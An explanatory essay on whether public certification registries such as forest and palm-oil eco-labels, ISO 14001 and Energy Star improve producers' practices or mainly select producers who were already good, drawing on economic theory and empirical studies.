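# Do public certification registries change developers' behaviour or only signal compliance?

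## What a certification registry is, and what counts as a change in behaviour

A certification registry is a public list of products, firms or test results that meet stated conditions. A government agency, trade association, charity or company may keep the list. Well-known registries cover health-record software, energy-saving appliances (the American Energy Star programme) and eco-labelled coffee, fish and timber. Many registries have an accompanying certification mark, a label that a product may carry once a certifier accepts that it meets the standard.

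The Chicago Board of Trade set up grades for wheat in 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers founded a bureau, later Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin (2010) recount this history in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of such schemes. They found many cases in which published information led buyers to better sellers, but less evidence that sellers improved. Improvement is also harder to establish, because the products on a list may have been good before they were listed.

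### From the standard to the list

In slides on secure software, NIST, the US standards agency, reduces the process to four questions: how should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week?

The answer to "how should it perform" is a standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, the agency's primer, use a water pipe as their example. A performance standard might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but let the maker choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it would work. They prefer performance standards where possible because these don't block new designs. They also warn that a standard can cover too little to achieve its aim. If a standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe deals only with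 the cord, a pot with a dangerous heating element will pass.

A producer who wants the mark applies, often pays a fee, and sends in samples or gives access to the factory. A laboratory tests the samples. Where a laboratory test is unsuitable, an inspector examines the installation or an auditor reviews the records. The resulting report goes to a certification body, which decides whether to grant the certificate. Certified products are then added to the registry.

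The list has no further effect unless somebody acts on it. A shopper may pay more for a listed product, or a purchasing office may refuse to buy unlisted ones. Dranove and Jin note that many American insurers will not pay for treatment in a hospital that lacks the industry's own credential, which gives hospitals a strong reason to get it.

Surveillance is the re-testing or inspection of products after listing, to check that they still comply. Certifiers can buy samples in shops or check the factory before goods leave it. For example, the US communications regulator requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to test samples and report the results every year. Products that fail can be removed from the list, which is called delisting. Some schemes make surveillance optional, and without it a list records only how a sample performed on the day of the test.

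Accreditation bodies assess whether laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial. These bodies are at the top of the chain of oversight, so they declare their own compliance with an international standard, and some also submit to review by their peers.

### Three choices in the design of a scheme

In a self-declaration, the maker states that a product conforms, based on its own tests or tests it has paid for, while in third-party certification an independent body does. Ordinary consumer goods can generally carry the European CE mark once the maker has signed a declaration that they comply with European law, whereas the German GS mark ("tested safety") requires a test by a state-approved independent laboratory. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties for false claims are adequate, or where the authorities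 can get bad products off the market. Certification should give more confidence because the certifier has no stake in the sale, although it does have a stake in its own fee.

A registry must also choose how much to publish. If it publishes only pass or fail and the pass mark is 80, a maker gains a great deal by going from 79 to 80 but nothing by going from 80 to 95. Publishing full results would reward both improvements, if buyers read them. In economic models that Dranove and Jin review, a certifier that knows each product's exact quality may still prefer to publish only pass or fail, because coarse grades let it earn more from weaker sellers.

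Schemes can be voluntary or mandatory. According to a well-known argument in economics, compulsion is unnecessary because disclosure will "unravel". Suppose four makers have products worth 90, 80, 70 and 60 to buyers who cannot tell them apart and so will pay the average, 75. The maker of the best product gains by proving its quality. The average of the other three drops to 70, so the maker of the product worth 80 now gains by doing the same, and then the maker of the one worth 70. Only the maker of the worst product stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality from that silence.

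The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that proof costs nothing and that buyers notice who is silent. If proof costs 12 in the same example, the best maker still comes forward because it gains 15, but the next would gain only 10 and stays out. The producers who join a voluntary list therefore tend to be the best ones, who had least to change. Real markets follow this pattern only loosely. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish their quality scores in the period that Jin studied, and although those that published did better on average, the two groups overlapped. Making publication compulsory brings in the rest, but it can discourage testing. For example, a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects has a reason to run fewer studies of them.

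### Why a mark might matter

The usual economic case for a mark starts with buyers who cannot see quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, models this with used cars. In one version, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

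Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, and treated diplomas as a kind of certification. His account also gives a reason to expect certification to improve products. When buyers judge by average quality, a seller who improves a product raises the average slightly, and all sellers share the reward. A credible mark lets the seller who made the improvement receive the reward.

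*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives a reason to expect no improvement even from a perfectly informative mark. In its example, an employer cannot see which applicants will produce 1 and which will produce 2. Education of level *y* costs weaker applicants *y* and stronger ones *y*/2, and is assumed not to affect productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants stay out if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* > 1. Stronger applicants qualify if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, a strong applicant nets 1.25 by qualifying and a weak one would net 0.5, compared with 1 for not qualifying.

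With certificates in place of education, the example describes a registry that shows buyers exactly who is good without changing anyone. The pass mark has to be between 1 and 2, because everyone qualifies if it is below 1, so it no longer separates anybody, and nobody tries to qualify if it is above 2. Because extra education earns nothing, each applicant chooses either none or exactly *y*\*, the pass mark, which is why researchers look for, among other things, products clustered right at a pass mark.

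The signalling argument depends on what Spence calls a critical assumption, that the signal costs good producers less than bad ones. Certificates that are easy for anyone to get violate this assumption. Dranove and Jin cite Edelman's study of TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal of trustworthiness without much checking. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

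### The sociologists' objection

Both economists assume that a mark, once buyers trust it, reflects something about the product. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations such as firms and schools adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work gets better. The official rules often fit the daily work badly, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff carry on in whatever way gets the job done, while the formal structure stays in place for outsiders to see. "Schools produce students, not learning," Meyer and Rowan write, meaning that schools count what the rules recognise and play down measures of achievement.

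Meyer and Rowan's prediction about inspection is the most relevant to registries. They predict that organisations whose practice differs from what they have on paper will try to keep inspection rare and ceremonial, because it can expose the gap, and that outsiders who have come to rely on these organisations will often go along. In Spence's model, by contrast, strong producers should want a demanding test, at least up to a point, because it keeps weak ones out. How listed firms react to a proposal for surprise re-tests is therefore a fair clue to which theory fits a given registry.

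Meyer and Rowan, who offered propositions rather than measurements, did not think that everything is ceremony. They argued that efficiency decides which organisations survive where customers can easily judge the output. A customer or a government can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. They added that the good faith on which decoupled organisations run need not be fraudulent, and may be a sensible way to get people's best efforts under rules that do not fit.

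Akerlof's case for a certification mark is strongest where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. Meyer and Rowan expect the gap between documented and actual practice to be widest under the same conditions. A registry is therefore most wanted where developers can most easily satisfy it without changing anything. This is commonly called checkbox compliance, which means meeting the letter of a requirement without improving the quality it stands for.

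### Separating the effects

Here, a registry changes a producer's behaviour only if the producer does something different because of it and the product works better in ordinary use as a result. A new compliance department would not be enough, and a higher test score might not be either.

An invented certification scheme for dishwashers uses a test scored out of 100. Before the scheme starts, the makers that later earn the mark score 72 on average and the others average 60. Two years later, the scores are as follows.

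| | Before the scheme | After |
|---|---|---|
| Makers with the mark | 72 | 80 |
| Other makers | 60 | 60 |

Of the 20-point gap in the later figures, 12 points were there before the scheme began, so a visitor who sees only those figures may wrongly credit the whole gap to the mark. Those 12 points are the selection effect, which arose because better producers were more likely to join. The other 8 points are the change since then. They measure the treatment effect, meaning the change that certification itself caused, provided that the makers with the mark would otherwise have stayed at 72.

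Nobody can observe what those makers would have done without the scheme. The other makers' flat score of 60 is only some evidence that nothing else was pushing scores up. Firms may have applied because they already had a better model on the way, so part of the 8 points would have come anyway. Or the other makers may have copied their certified rivals and would otherwise have slipped to 57, in which case the scheme helped them even though their score stayed flat.

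Now suppose someone measures the same machines in people's kitchens, with real dirt and badly stacked plates, and finds that the certified makers have improved by 3 points there. Then 5 of the 8 points exist only on the test. This is building to the test, which means raising the test result by more than performance in ordinary use. It can happen without cheating, because an engineer who knows the test cycle will tune the machine for it, but it can also involve cheating. In Chicago's public elementary schools, Jacob and Levitt (whose work Dranove and Jin review) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year, and the rate rose after the city began to hold schools to account for low scores.

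So in the dishwasher example the visitor's 20 points shrink to 3. The scheme may still be worth having. If half of all buyers chose the better makers at first and three-quarters do once they can see the mark, the average machine sold rises from 66 to 69 even if no maker changes anything. Buyers benefit from that rise, but it doesn't show whether developers behave differently.

### How researchers estimate the parts

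*The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* (Blackman and Rivera, 2010) explains why the two simplest comparisons are misleading. Comparing certified producers with their own past works only if nothing else changed. Coffee growers may earn more after certification because the world price of coffee rose. Comparing certified producers with uncertified ones works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Certified organic farms may lose less soil because the farmers who applied were already controlling erosion.

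Combining the two comparisons avoids many of their problems. Researchers measure both groups before and after, then subtract the change among the uncertified from the change among the certified. If the other dishwasher makers had gone from 60 to 64, the before-and-after comparison alone would give 8, the comparison between groups alone would give 16, and the combination would give 4. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

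When nobody took measurements before certification, researchers often use matching, which pairs each certified producer with an uncertified one of similar size, education and history and compares the two. Matching can account only for characteristics that were recorded. If better managers are more likely to seek certification and also run better farms, and nobody measured management, the comparison remains biased. A related technique uses a factor that affects a producer's chance of certification but doesn't otherwise affect quality, such as distance to the certifier's office, though convincing examples are rare.

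Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure the effect of certification. The organisers draw lots among qualified and willing applicants to decide who is certified first, so that the two groups differ only by chance. They have to plan this before the scheme opens, and few do. Blackman and Rivera found 37 studies of the effects of certification on farms, fisheries, forests and tourism businesses, and judged that 14 had a credible comparison. None had used random assignment, and none had measured both certified and uncertified producers before and after certification. More evidence has appeared since then. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds and reviews impact evaluations, drew on 43 rigorous evaluations of agricultural certification alone.

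Bunching analysis needs no control group. Researchers plot the scores of all products on the market and look for bunching, an unusual concentration at or just past the pass mark, often with a dip just below it. They estimate the smooth curve the scores would have followed without a pass mark, and the excess over that curve shows roughly how many products were adjusted to pass. Bunching is good evidence that producers responded, since selection alone would be unlikely to put so many products exactly at the mark. It shows little about producers far from the mark, and it does not distinguish a better dishwasher from one tuned to the test cycle. To make that distinction, researchers need a second measurement that producers did not prepare for, such as records from actual use or a test whose details producers did not know in advance.

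## Do eco-labels improve producers or pick out the good ones?

Satellite images cover both certified and uncertified forests, so researchers who study eco-labels on timber and palm oil can see what producers were doing years before they applied for the label. This is rarely possible with other registries. The researchers have often found that producers who joined were already behaving well. In a few places, they have also found that producers behaved better after joining, mostly where they still had practices to change.

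### Why good producers join first

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, runs the leading forest label in the tropics. As Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) explain in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, an independent, accredited certifying body audits each forest against ten principles. These include obeying the law, respecting indigenous people's rights, keeping a management plan and protecting forests of high conservation value. If a forest falls short, the auditors issue corrective action requests, which list the changes the manager must make to get or keep the certificate. A certificate lasts five years, and auditors return every year.

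Growers, buyers and campaign groups negotiate the standard of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which covered about a fifth of the world's palm oil by 2017. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules after a 2013 revision. Plantings made since November 2005 could not replace primary forest or land of high conservation value. Growers also had to leave buffer strips along rivers, avoid steep slopes and fire, and get the consent of local communities. They could still clear forest that had already been logged or degraded, and they could plant on peat if the area was not extensive.

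Coffee growers can choose among several labels. Fairtrade guarantees a price meant to cover the average cost of sustainable production and pays a premium to invest in shared projects. Organic standards, which vary by country and region, rule out most synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Auditors for these labels assess farming and labour practices against checklists.

In all these schemes a producer pays for the audit and for any changes the audit requires. Good producers have less to change. Suppose a label is worth 10 a year to a coffee farm and the audit costs 2. A farm will join if complying costs it less than 8. If compliance costs are spread evenly from 0 (for farms that already comply) to 20, 40 per cent of farms join. The average joiner spends 4 on changes, while the average farm would have to spend 10.

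If farms can sell only 30 per cent of their crop under the label, the label is worth 3 and only farms with compliance costs below 1 will join. They make up 5 per cent of all farms and spend an average of 0.5 on changes, so almost none of them needed to improve.

*Is Voluntary Certification of Tropical Agricultural Commodities Achieving Sustainability Goals for Small-Scale Producers?* (DeFries, Fanzo and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 40 per cent of the world's coffee met a certification standard in 2012 but only 12 per cent was sold as certified. It is therefore realistic to assume that 30 per cent of compliant coffee is sold as certified. Growers met the standard for the rest without earning a premium.

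In Spence's model, a mark is informative because good producers can earn it at a lower cost than bad ones. A label that sorts producers well will therefore enrol few that it could reform. Organisers sometimes add to this effect through their choice of whom to recruit. Early promoters of the FSC label in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed rather than those with serious deforestation or illegal logging.

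Corrective action requests roughly show how much entrants had to change, and Blackman and colleagues review several studies of them. One study of more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forests found that most dealt with minor procedural issues, and more with social, economic and legal matters than with the state of the forest. Another, of 129 randomly selected forests in 21 countries, found that most requests called for substantive changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance published that second study about its own SmartWood certificates, so it had an interest in the result. Neither study can establish whether managers would have made the changes without an auditor, which would require a comparison group.

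### Certified forests in Mexico

Blackman and colleagues linked land records, logging permits and certification records to satellite images that show which 30-metre squares of land lost their trees each year from 2001 to 2012. Their sample has 2,946 forests that never held FSC certificates and 64 that did at some point, most of which belong to communities. The certified forests were on average much larger and farther from cities than the others, and remote forests tend to lose fewer trees whoever manages them.

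To deal with such differences, Blackman and colleagues matched each certified forest with up to four uncertified ones in the same region with similar features, such as size, altitude and distance to a city. They then tested whether clearing in each forest changed when the forest was certified, after allowing for changes that affected all forests in a given year. This removes the influence of anything constant about a forest, including a good manager who was there throughout. In another test, they used only forests that were certified at some point and compared their certified years with their other years.

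None of these comparisons found an effect on deforestation. In the main models, estimated clearing was 18 to 33 per cent higher in certified years, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Separate analyses of northern and southern Mexico, of selectively logged forests, and of each year before and after certification also found no effect. The journal version, which Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter published in 2018, reached the same conclusion.

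The result is weaker evidence against the label than it may appear. The average forest in the sample lost only about 0.1 per cent of its area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent. The margin of error in the matched comparison is also wide, from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80 per cent more, so a useful reduction remains possible. The satellite data record cleared land but not degradation, such as the loss of the best trees from a standing forest, which may be where the FSC's logging rules matter most.

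Blackman and colleagues found six earlier studies of forest certification that tried to control for selection. In Peru and Cameroon, certification did not reduce deforestation, and in Sweden, certified owners broke the rules on valuable forest areas as often as others did. Effects in the Brazilian Amazon were minor, and the researchers there thought this was because the best-run forests were the ones that joined. Certified loggers in Honduras used gentler methods, but fewer trees grew back on their plots.

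The sixth study, by Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, compared certified and similar uncertified forests in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, before and after certification. It found that the FSC label reduced deforestation but increased perforation, meaning small clearings in otherwise intact forest. This was the only one of the six with measurements from several periods, so a poor research design does not explain why it disagrees with the other five. However, the Mexican study also had measurements over time and found no effect.

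### Palm oil in Indonesia

The best evidence that a certificate changed producers' behaviour also shows how much selection can accompany such a change. Carlson and colleagues used satellite data to track forest loss and fires from 2001 to 2015 on 2,331 Indonesian oil-palm plantations, 163 of which supplied mills that had certified with the RSPO or formally announced that they would.

The certified plantations were old, having begun planting in 1993 on average, and by March 2017 none begun after 2008 had a certificate. In 2000, years before the scheme existed, forest covered 12 per cent of the land that would later be certified and 36 per cent of the rest. By 2015 the certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of the forest remaining inside Indonesian oil-palm plantations. Anyone who compared the two groups that year would have found less deforestation and fewer fires on certified land,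 largely because there was less forest left to clear.

Carlson and colleagues then compared certified plantations with uncertified ones on the same island that had similar histories of forest loss up to 2008. They estimate that certification cut the rate of deforestation by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 per cent of the remaining forest a year. The estimated reduction in primary forest deforestation was similar but slightly less certain. Certification had no detectable effect on clearing in peatland. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but this difference began several years before certification, so the researchers did not attribute it to certification.

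A third is a large proportional effect, but it saved only about 21 square kilometres of forest by 2015. Certified plantations cleared 91 square kilometres after joining. Since 2000 they had lost 1,657 square kilometres, or 84 per cent of the forest they started with, while the uncertified plantations in the comparison had lost 38 per cent.

About 97 per cent of the forest loss on certified plantations came before their mills announced that they would seek certification. This may be because a plantation needs a working mill to qualify and enough palms to supply it, so companies finish developing an estate before applying. But companies that expected certification to restrict them also had a reason to clear land sooner.

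To explore whether growers rushed to clear land before the rules applied, Carlson and colleagues repeated the analysis with plantations matched only on their history up to 2003, the year before the RSPO was founded. Any such rush would then count as an effect of the scheme. Deforestation on certified plantations was 36 per cent higher than in the comparison group four to eight years before certification. Afterwards it was 20 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test cannot distinguish a rush from ordinary plantation development, and the researchers call strategic clearing speculation. If it did happen, the forest cleared in anticipation of the scheme offsets part of the measured benefit. Any registry that announces its conditions well before it enforces them runs a similar risk.

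In *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), an article on the environmental news site Mongabay, Carlson said that the RSPO standard as then written could not satisfy companies that had promised zero deforestation, because certified plantations were still losing forest. She did not conclude that buyers should abandon the scheme.

### What certification does for farmers

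Farm labels are also meant to improve growers' lives, which researchers study mostly through household surveys. DeFries and colleagues searched for studies of certified bananas, cocoa, coffee, palm oil and tea. Of 2,658 papers that matched their search terms, 185 looked relevant and only 16 had a credible comparison group. Those 16 covered 24 combinations of place, crop and label, of which 20 were for coffee and none were for cocoa or palm oil.

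On average, certified farms did better than comparable uncertified ones on 34 per cent of the outcomes measured, worse on 8 per cent and no differently on 58 per cent. This is too many good results to be luck, but the tally gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one, and "no different" may only mean that a survey was too small to detect a difference. The breakdown by outcome is more useful, as it shows that revenue from the certified crop was better in 56 per cent of comparisons but household income in only 24 per cent.

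Oya, Schaefer and colleagues (2017) found the same fading effect in *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes*, their review of the 43 evaluations mentioned earlier. Certified producers received prices about 14 per cent higher and earned about 11 per cent more from the certified crop. All outcomes are on a standardised percentage scale so that they can be compared, so these figures are not literal changes in money. Yields did not rise, and neither did total household income, partly because many families also live on other crops or off-farm work.

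Hired workers' wages were 13 per cent lower at certified employers, although all the statistically significant results came from one research team. Few studies covered each outcome, and very few had a low risk of bias. A journal version, Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou (2018), *The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries*, calls the evidence "limited and mixed".

The evidence has not improved much since. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025), in *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, reviewed studies with strong causal designs for the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The Fund counts 45 impact evaluations in the review, covering certification and land-rights reform together. There were enough land-rights studies to pool their results statistically, but the certification studies were too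 few and too different from one another. Harvey, Black and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of sustainability certification schemes and labels on greenhouse gas emissions*, found that some schemes give producers tools for managing their emissions, but that there is too little evidence that the tools work.

### ISO 14001: certifying the management system

The FSC and the RSPO restrict what happens to the land, but ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, sets no limits on pollution beyond requiring a commitment to obey the law. A factory earns the certificate by having a written policy, targets that it chooses itself, trained staff, records and internal audits. All of these can exist only on paper, so the standard is a good test of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan predicted.

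The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American plants certified to ISO 14001 complied better with environmental regulations, on average, than uncertified ones. But Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that the results depend on whether a certified plant follows the standard day to day. A list of certificates does not show which plants do, so a buyer can use it to judge certified plants on average but not any particular plant.

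Managers also choose how faithfully their plant follows the standard. Those who take it seriously may run a cleaner plant for other reasons, so some of the difference that Aravind and Christmann found may come from selection among the certified plants.

### Could a label work on producers who never join?

Defenders of eco-labels can object that all these comparisons may miss the ways a label does good. It might drive bad producers out of the market or change what the whole industry regards as acceptable. If uncertified growers copy their certified neighbours, as the rival makers might in the dishwasher example, the comparisons understate the label's effect.

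Eco-labels can exclude uncertified producers from the market only if buyers refuse their goods. When a fifth of the world's palm oil was certified, the other four-fifths still found buyers. A food company that switches to certified oil can reduce the recent deforestation in its own supply, but the forest is no better off if someone else buys the oil it used to buy. Uncertified plantations, most of which belonged to growers outside the scheme, held over 99 per cent of the forest left on Indonesian oil-palm land.

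Carlson and colleagues give several reasons why growers with a lot of forest stay out of the RSPO. Indonesian regulations required companies to use all the arable land they leased, including forested land, so a grower who set forest aside for the RSPO risked breaking the law. Plantations with recent or planned clearing also faced extra assessments and might owe compensation. Companies with sustainability goals could avoid these problems by leasing land without forest. The scheme therefore excluded firms with a lot of forest to lose, whose conduct mattered most.

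The argument about industry norms is harder to assess, because testing it would mean comparing whole regions or industries, and few schemes were designed to allow that. The timing in Indonesia offers little support for it. The first RSPO certificate there dates from 2009, but deforestation across all the plantations that Carlson and colleagues mapped kept rising until 2012, then fell from 6.5 to 4.0 per cent a year by 2015. A change in norms may have contributed to the fall, but many other things may have too.

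A company can also certify an old estate while it continues clearing a new one, which makes the label look better than it is when estates are compared. RSPO members in Indonesia held 228 uncertified plantations alongside the 163 certified ones. The rules on primary forest applied to all of the members' land, but Carlson and colleagues thought the scheme also needed routine monitoring of forest loss on the uncertified part. Blackman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring all of each Mexican forest, including parts outside the certificate, so they would still have counted clearing that moved from one part to another.

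Certification can also make information public, a benefit that comparisons of producers leave out. The RSPO publishes audit reports with plantation boundaries, in an industry where land deals are usually secret, and Carlson and colleagues used those maps in their study. However, growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the conservation areas inside their plantations, so outsiders could not use satellites to check whether that forest remained.

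### How far the entrant has to move, and who gets the premium

The clearest improvements, under two different labels, both come from Kalimantan. Carlson and colleagues found that RSPO certification cut deforestation there by 40 per cent but had no detectable effect in Sumatra. In 2000, forest covered 19 per cent of the certified plantations in Kalimantan and about 5 per cent of those in Sumatra. We would expect this result if certification changes producers' behaviour only where they would otherwise have done something the standard forbids. The low rate of clearing in Mexico fits the same explanation. However, the Indonesian comparison covers only two islands, and the satellite data may have been too coarse to detect an effect on the little forest left in Sumatra.

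A producer entering a scheme also needs a reason to change, and shoppers provide less of one than the popularity of labels suggests. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* pooled 49 studies with about 150,000 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found a small effect on online choices and almost none offline. Much of the demand for certified goods comes from companies. By 2017, almost 400 firms dealing in palm oil, soy, timber or cattle had made public sustainability commitments, and more than half of the commitments referred to certification. A firm that needs certified goods to keep such a promise has little reason to buy more than the promise requires, which may be part of why so much certified coffee is sold without the label.

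Even where buyers pay extra, the money may not reach the farmers who have to change their practices. Oya and colleagues describe co-operatives that sell only part of their members' certified crop at the higher price, then split the gain among so many farmers that each gets very little. Traders do not always provide the credit promised under the rules, and managers or local elites sometimes control how the premium is spent. The poorest growers often cannot afford to enter. Schemes worked better when an aid organisation, a local government or the industry helped farmers meet the standard and find buyers. That help makes compliance cheaper for farms that would otherwise stay out because they have the most to change.

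A stricter standard would not solve the problem alone. Carlson and colleagues expected that banning all clearing of forest and peat would raise the cost of certification and drive out growers, especially small and medium-sized ones. The RSPO had added an optional higher tier, RSPO NEXT, for growers willing to accept such rules. An optional tier keeps the other growers in the scheme, but it is likely to attract those with no forest left to clear, just as the basic certificate did. Carlson and colleagues also suggested a price premium linked to forest conservation. If buyers paid it according to the area of forest still standing, it would be worth most to the growers who now have the least reason to join.

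## Energy Star: what a pass mark does to product design

American law requires manufacturers to declare a refrigerator's electricity use as a single number, whether or not the model carries a certification label. Researchers can therefore compare nearly every model on sale with the pass mark for Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label, which they could not do for forests or coffee farms. The comparison shows that manufacturers designed many refrigerators to meet the pass mark exactly. It is harder to establish whether American homes use less electricity as a result, because that depends on what manufacturers would have sold without the label.

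### How the programme works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992, and the programme covers more than 60 kinds of product. The mark is a simple logo with no technical information. To carry it, the EPA requires a large appliance to use a certain percentage less electricity than the federal minimum standard allows (Houde, 2022, *Bunching with the Stars*). That standard allows more electricity for bigger refrigerators and for those with an ice maker, so a large model with the mark may use more than a small one without it.

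To earn the Energy Star mark, a refrigerator had to use at least 10 per cent less energy than the legal limit until January 2004, 15 per cent less until April 2008 and 20 per cent less for some years after that. Before revising the threshold, the EPA considers how many products already qualify and what better technology is available, and consults manufacturers, retailers and environmental groups. It usually announces the new threshold a year ahead. Existing models that miss it lose the mark.

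For most of the programme's history, listing a model publicly cost almost nothing. Makers already had to measure electricity use for the legal minimum and for EnergyGuide, a mandatory yellow label that shows each model's estimated running cost. They then only had to send the EPA a list of qualifying models, until a covert test by government auditors in 2010 led the agency to bring in independent testing.

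Other organisations tie purchasing rules and rebates to the list. Federal agencies must generally buy certified or similarly efficient products. Electricity companies ran 87 rebate schemes for certified refrigerators in 2008 and 133 in 2010 (Houde, 2018, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*). In 2010 and 2011, 44 states used federal stimulus money to offer their own rebates of $50 to $600.

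The first Trump administration proposed to stop funding Energy Star and charge manufacturers a licensing fee instead. In 2026 the programme moved from the EPA to the Department of Energy, which is now responsible for both the federal minimum standards and the mark defined in relation to them.

### Which makers improve

Suppose a refrigerator uses *e*₀ kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year and the threshold is lower, at *e*\*. Cutting its use costs the maker *c* per refrigerator for each kWh saved. The mark is worth *P* per refrigerator, whether through a higher price, a rebate or easier sales. The maker improves the product if the cost of reaching the threshold, *c*(*e*₀ − *e*\*), is no more than *P*.

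Suppose a model must use 400 kWh or less to earn the mark, each kWh saved costs its maker $1, and the mark is worth $40. The maker of a 420 kWh model can spend $20 to gain $40, so it redesigns the model to use exactly 400. A maker at 440 breaks even. A maker at 450 would have to spend $50 for a mark worth $40, so it does nothing. A 360 kWh model already earns the mark, and its maker gains nothing more from the mark by improving it further. If all makers behave this way, products pile up at 400 and disappear from the range between 400 and 440.

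If models are spread evenly, a mark worth $40 to makers leads them to redesign some models to earn it, saving 20 kWh per redesigned model on average. Doubling the mark's value to $80 doubles both the range of models redesigned and their average saving, so the total saving quadruples. A mark that shoppers do not recognise is worth almost nothing to makers, so they redesign hardly any products to earn it.

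A stricter threshold does not necessarily save more energy. If the EPA lowers it from 400 to 380, manufacturers will improve models that started between 380 and 420 to meet it. But a model that started at 430 and had been improved to 400 would now need $50 of improvements in total, so its maker gives up the mark and can go back to the cheaper design. If models are evenly spread, the total saving is the same as before. Tightening the threshold saves more when many models are close enough to reach it, when efficiency has become cheaper to build, or when the mark has become more valuable.

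The 360 kWh model in the example may exist only because some shoppers compare running costs themselves and pay extra for it. If they start relying on the label instead, its maker can save $40 by raising consumption back to 400 kWh and still keep the label. A cluster of products at the pass mark can therefore include some that became less efficient.

### Refrigerators at the pass mark

Houde used records from the Federal Trade Commission, the EPA and the state of California to assemble data on the refrigerator models offered in the United States from 2003 to 2011. The models clustered at two efficiency levels, the legal minimum and the Energy Star threshold. Few exceeded the threshold except when the EPA had announced a stricter one.

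When the threshold moved, the second cluster moved with it. Manufacturers released models that met the new threshold the year it was announced and dropped the old ones after it took effect. When the EPA announced the 2008 threshold, all but one manufacturer said they could not have new models ready in time. Most of them had such models on sale within a year of the announcement, according to *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2013), an early draft of the same research. Regulators should be cautious about manufacturers' estimates of what they can achieve.

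Each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds of model, so the clusters don't simply reflect a split between good and bad makers. They also didn't appear as soon as the mark was available. Energy Star reached the refrigerator market in 1997, but the spread of models in 1999 looked much like that in 1995. Houde suggests in a 2013 draft that firms did not yet believe shoppers valued the mark highly, which means a small *P* in the example above.

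Most of the improvement in refrigerators' measured electricity use is likely to carry over to homes. A refrigerator runs all day whatever its owner does, so measurements are a better guide to home use than they are for dishwashers or cars. They can still be wrong. In 2010 the EPA withdrew the mark from 21 models after a competitor reported that two manufacturers had understated the models' electricity use.

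Bunching was just as clear among room air conditioners. It was weaker among dishwashers, and many clothes washers went well past the threshold. Houde suspects this is because the rules for dishwashers and clothes washers combine energy and water use, which may make it hard for manufacturers to hit a precise level.

### Who gets the premium

Manufacturers put the mark on their better-equipped models. Among refrigerators that met the 2008 threshold, 25 per cent had a stainless steel finish, against 9 per cent of models that never qualified. The qualifying models had an average list price of $1,719, compared with $1,540 for the others. Some of that difference comes from the steel, ice makers and extra space, so it does not measure the value of the mark.

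Houde therefore used sales records from a large retailer to look for refrigerators that were identical except for the mark. Of the 2,752 models it sold, 1,193 lost the mark in April 2008 because of the new threshold. Relative to other models, their list prices fell by 1.7 to 5.9 per cent and the prices shoppers paid fell by 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. The decertified models did not become cheaper in absolute terms; other models became more expensive, perhaps partly because of the recession then under way. When Houde compared the decertified models only with those that kept the mark, most estimates of the change in selling prices were indistinguishable from zero.

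The 2010 withdrawal gives clearer evidence because it came as a surprise and involved few models. List prices of the affected refrigerators fell by about 6 per cent and stayed down. The retailer's selling prices fell by 1.4 to 4.1 per cent, then recovered after about 12 weeks. However, these models also received new EnergyGuide labels showing higher electricity use, so losing the mark may not explain all of the fall in prices.

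Houde's third comparison used 50 pairs of refrigerators. The two models in each pair had the same brand, size, design and features but differed in electricity use, and in many pairs only one had the mark. The retailer's markup was 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher on a model with the mark, beyond any effect of its lower electricity use. Across the three comparisons, the estimated premium for the mark was 1 to 6 per cent of the price. In other sales data, losing the mark cut the prices of clothes washers and dishwashers by about 8 per cent.

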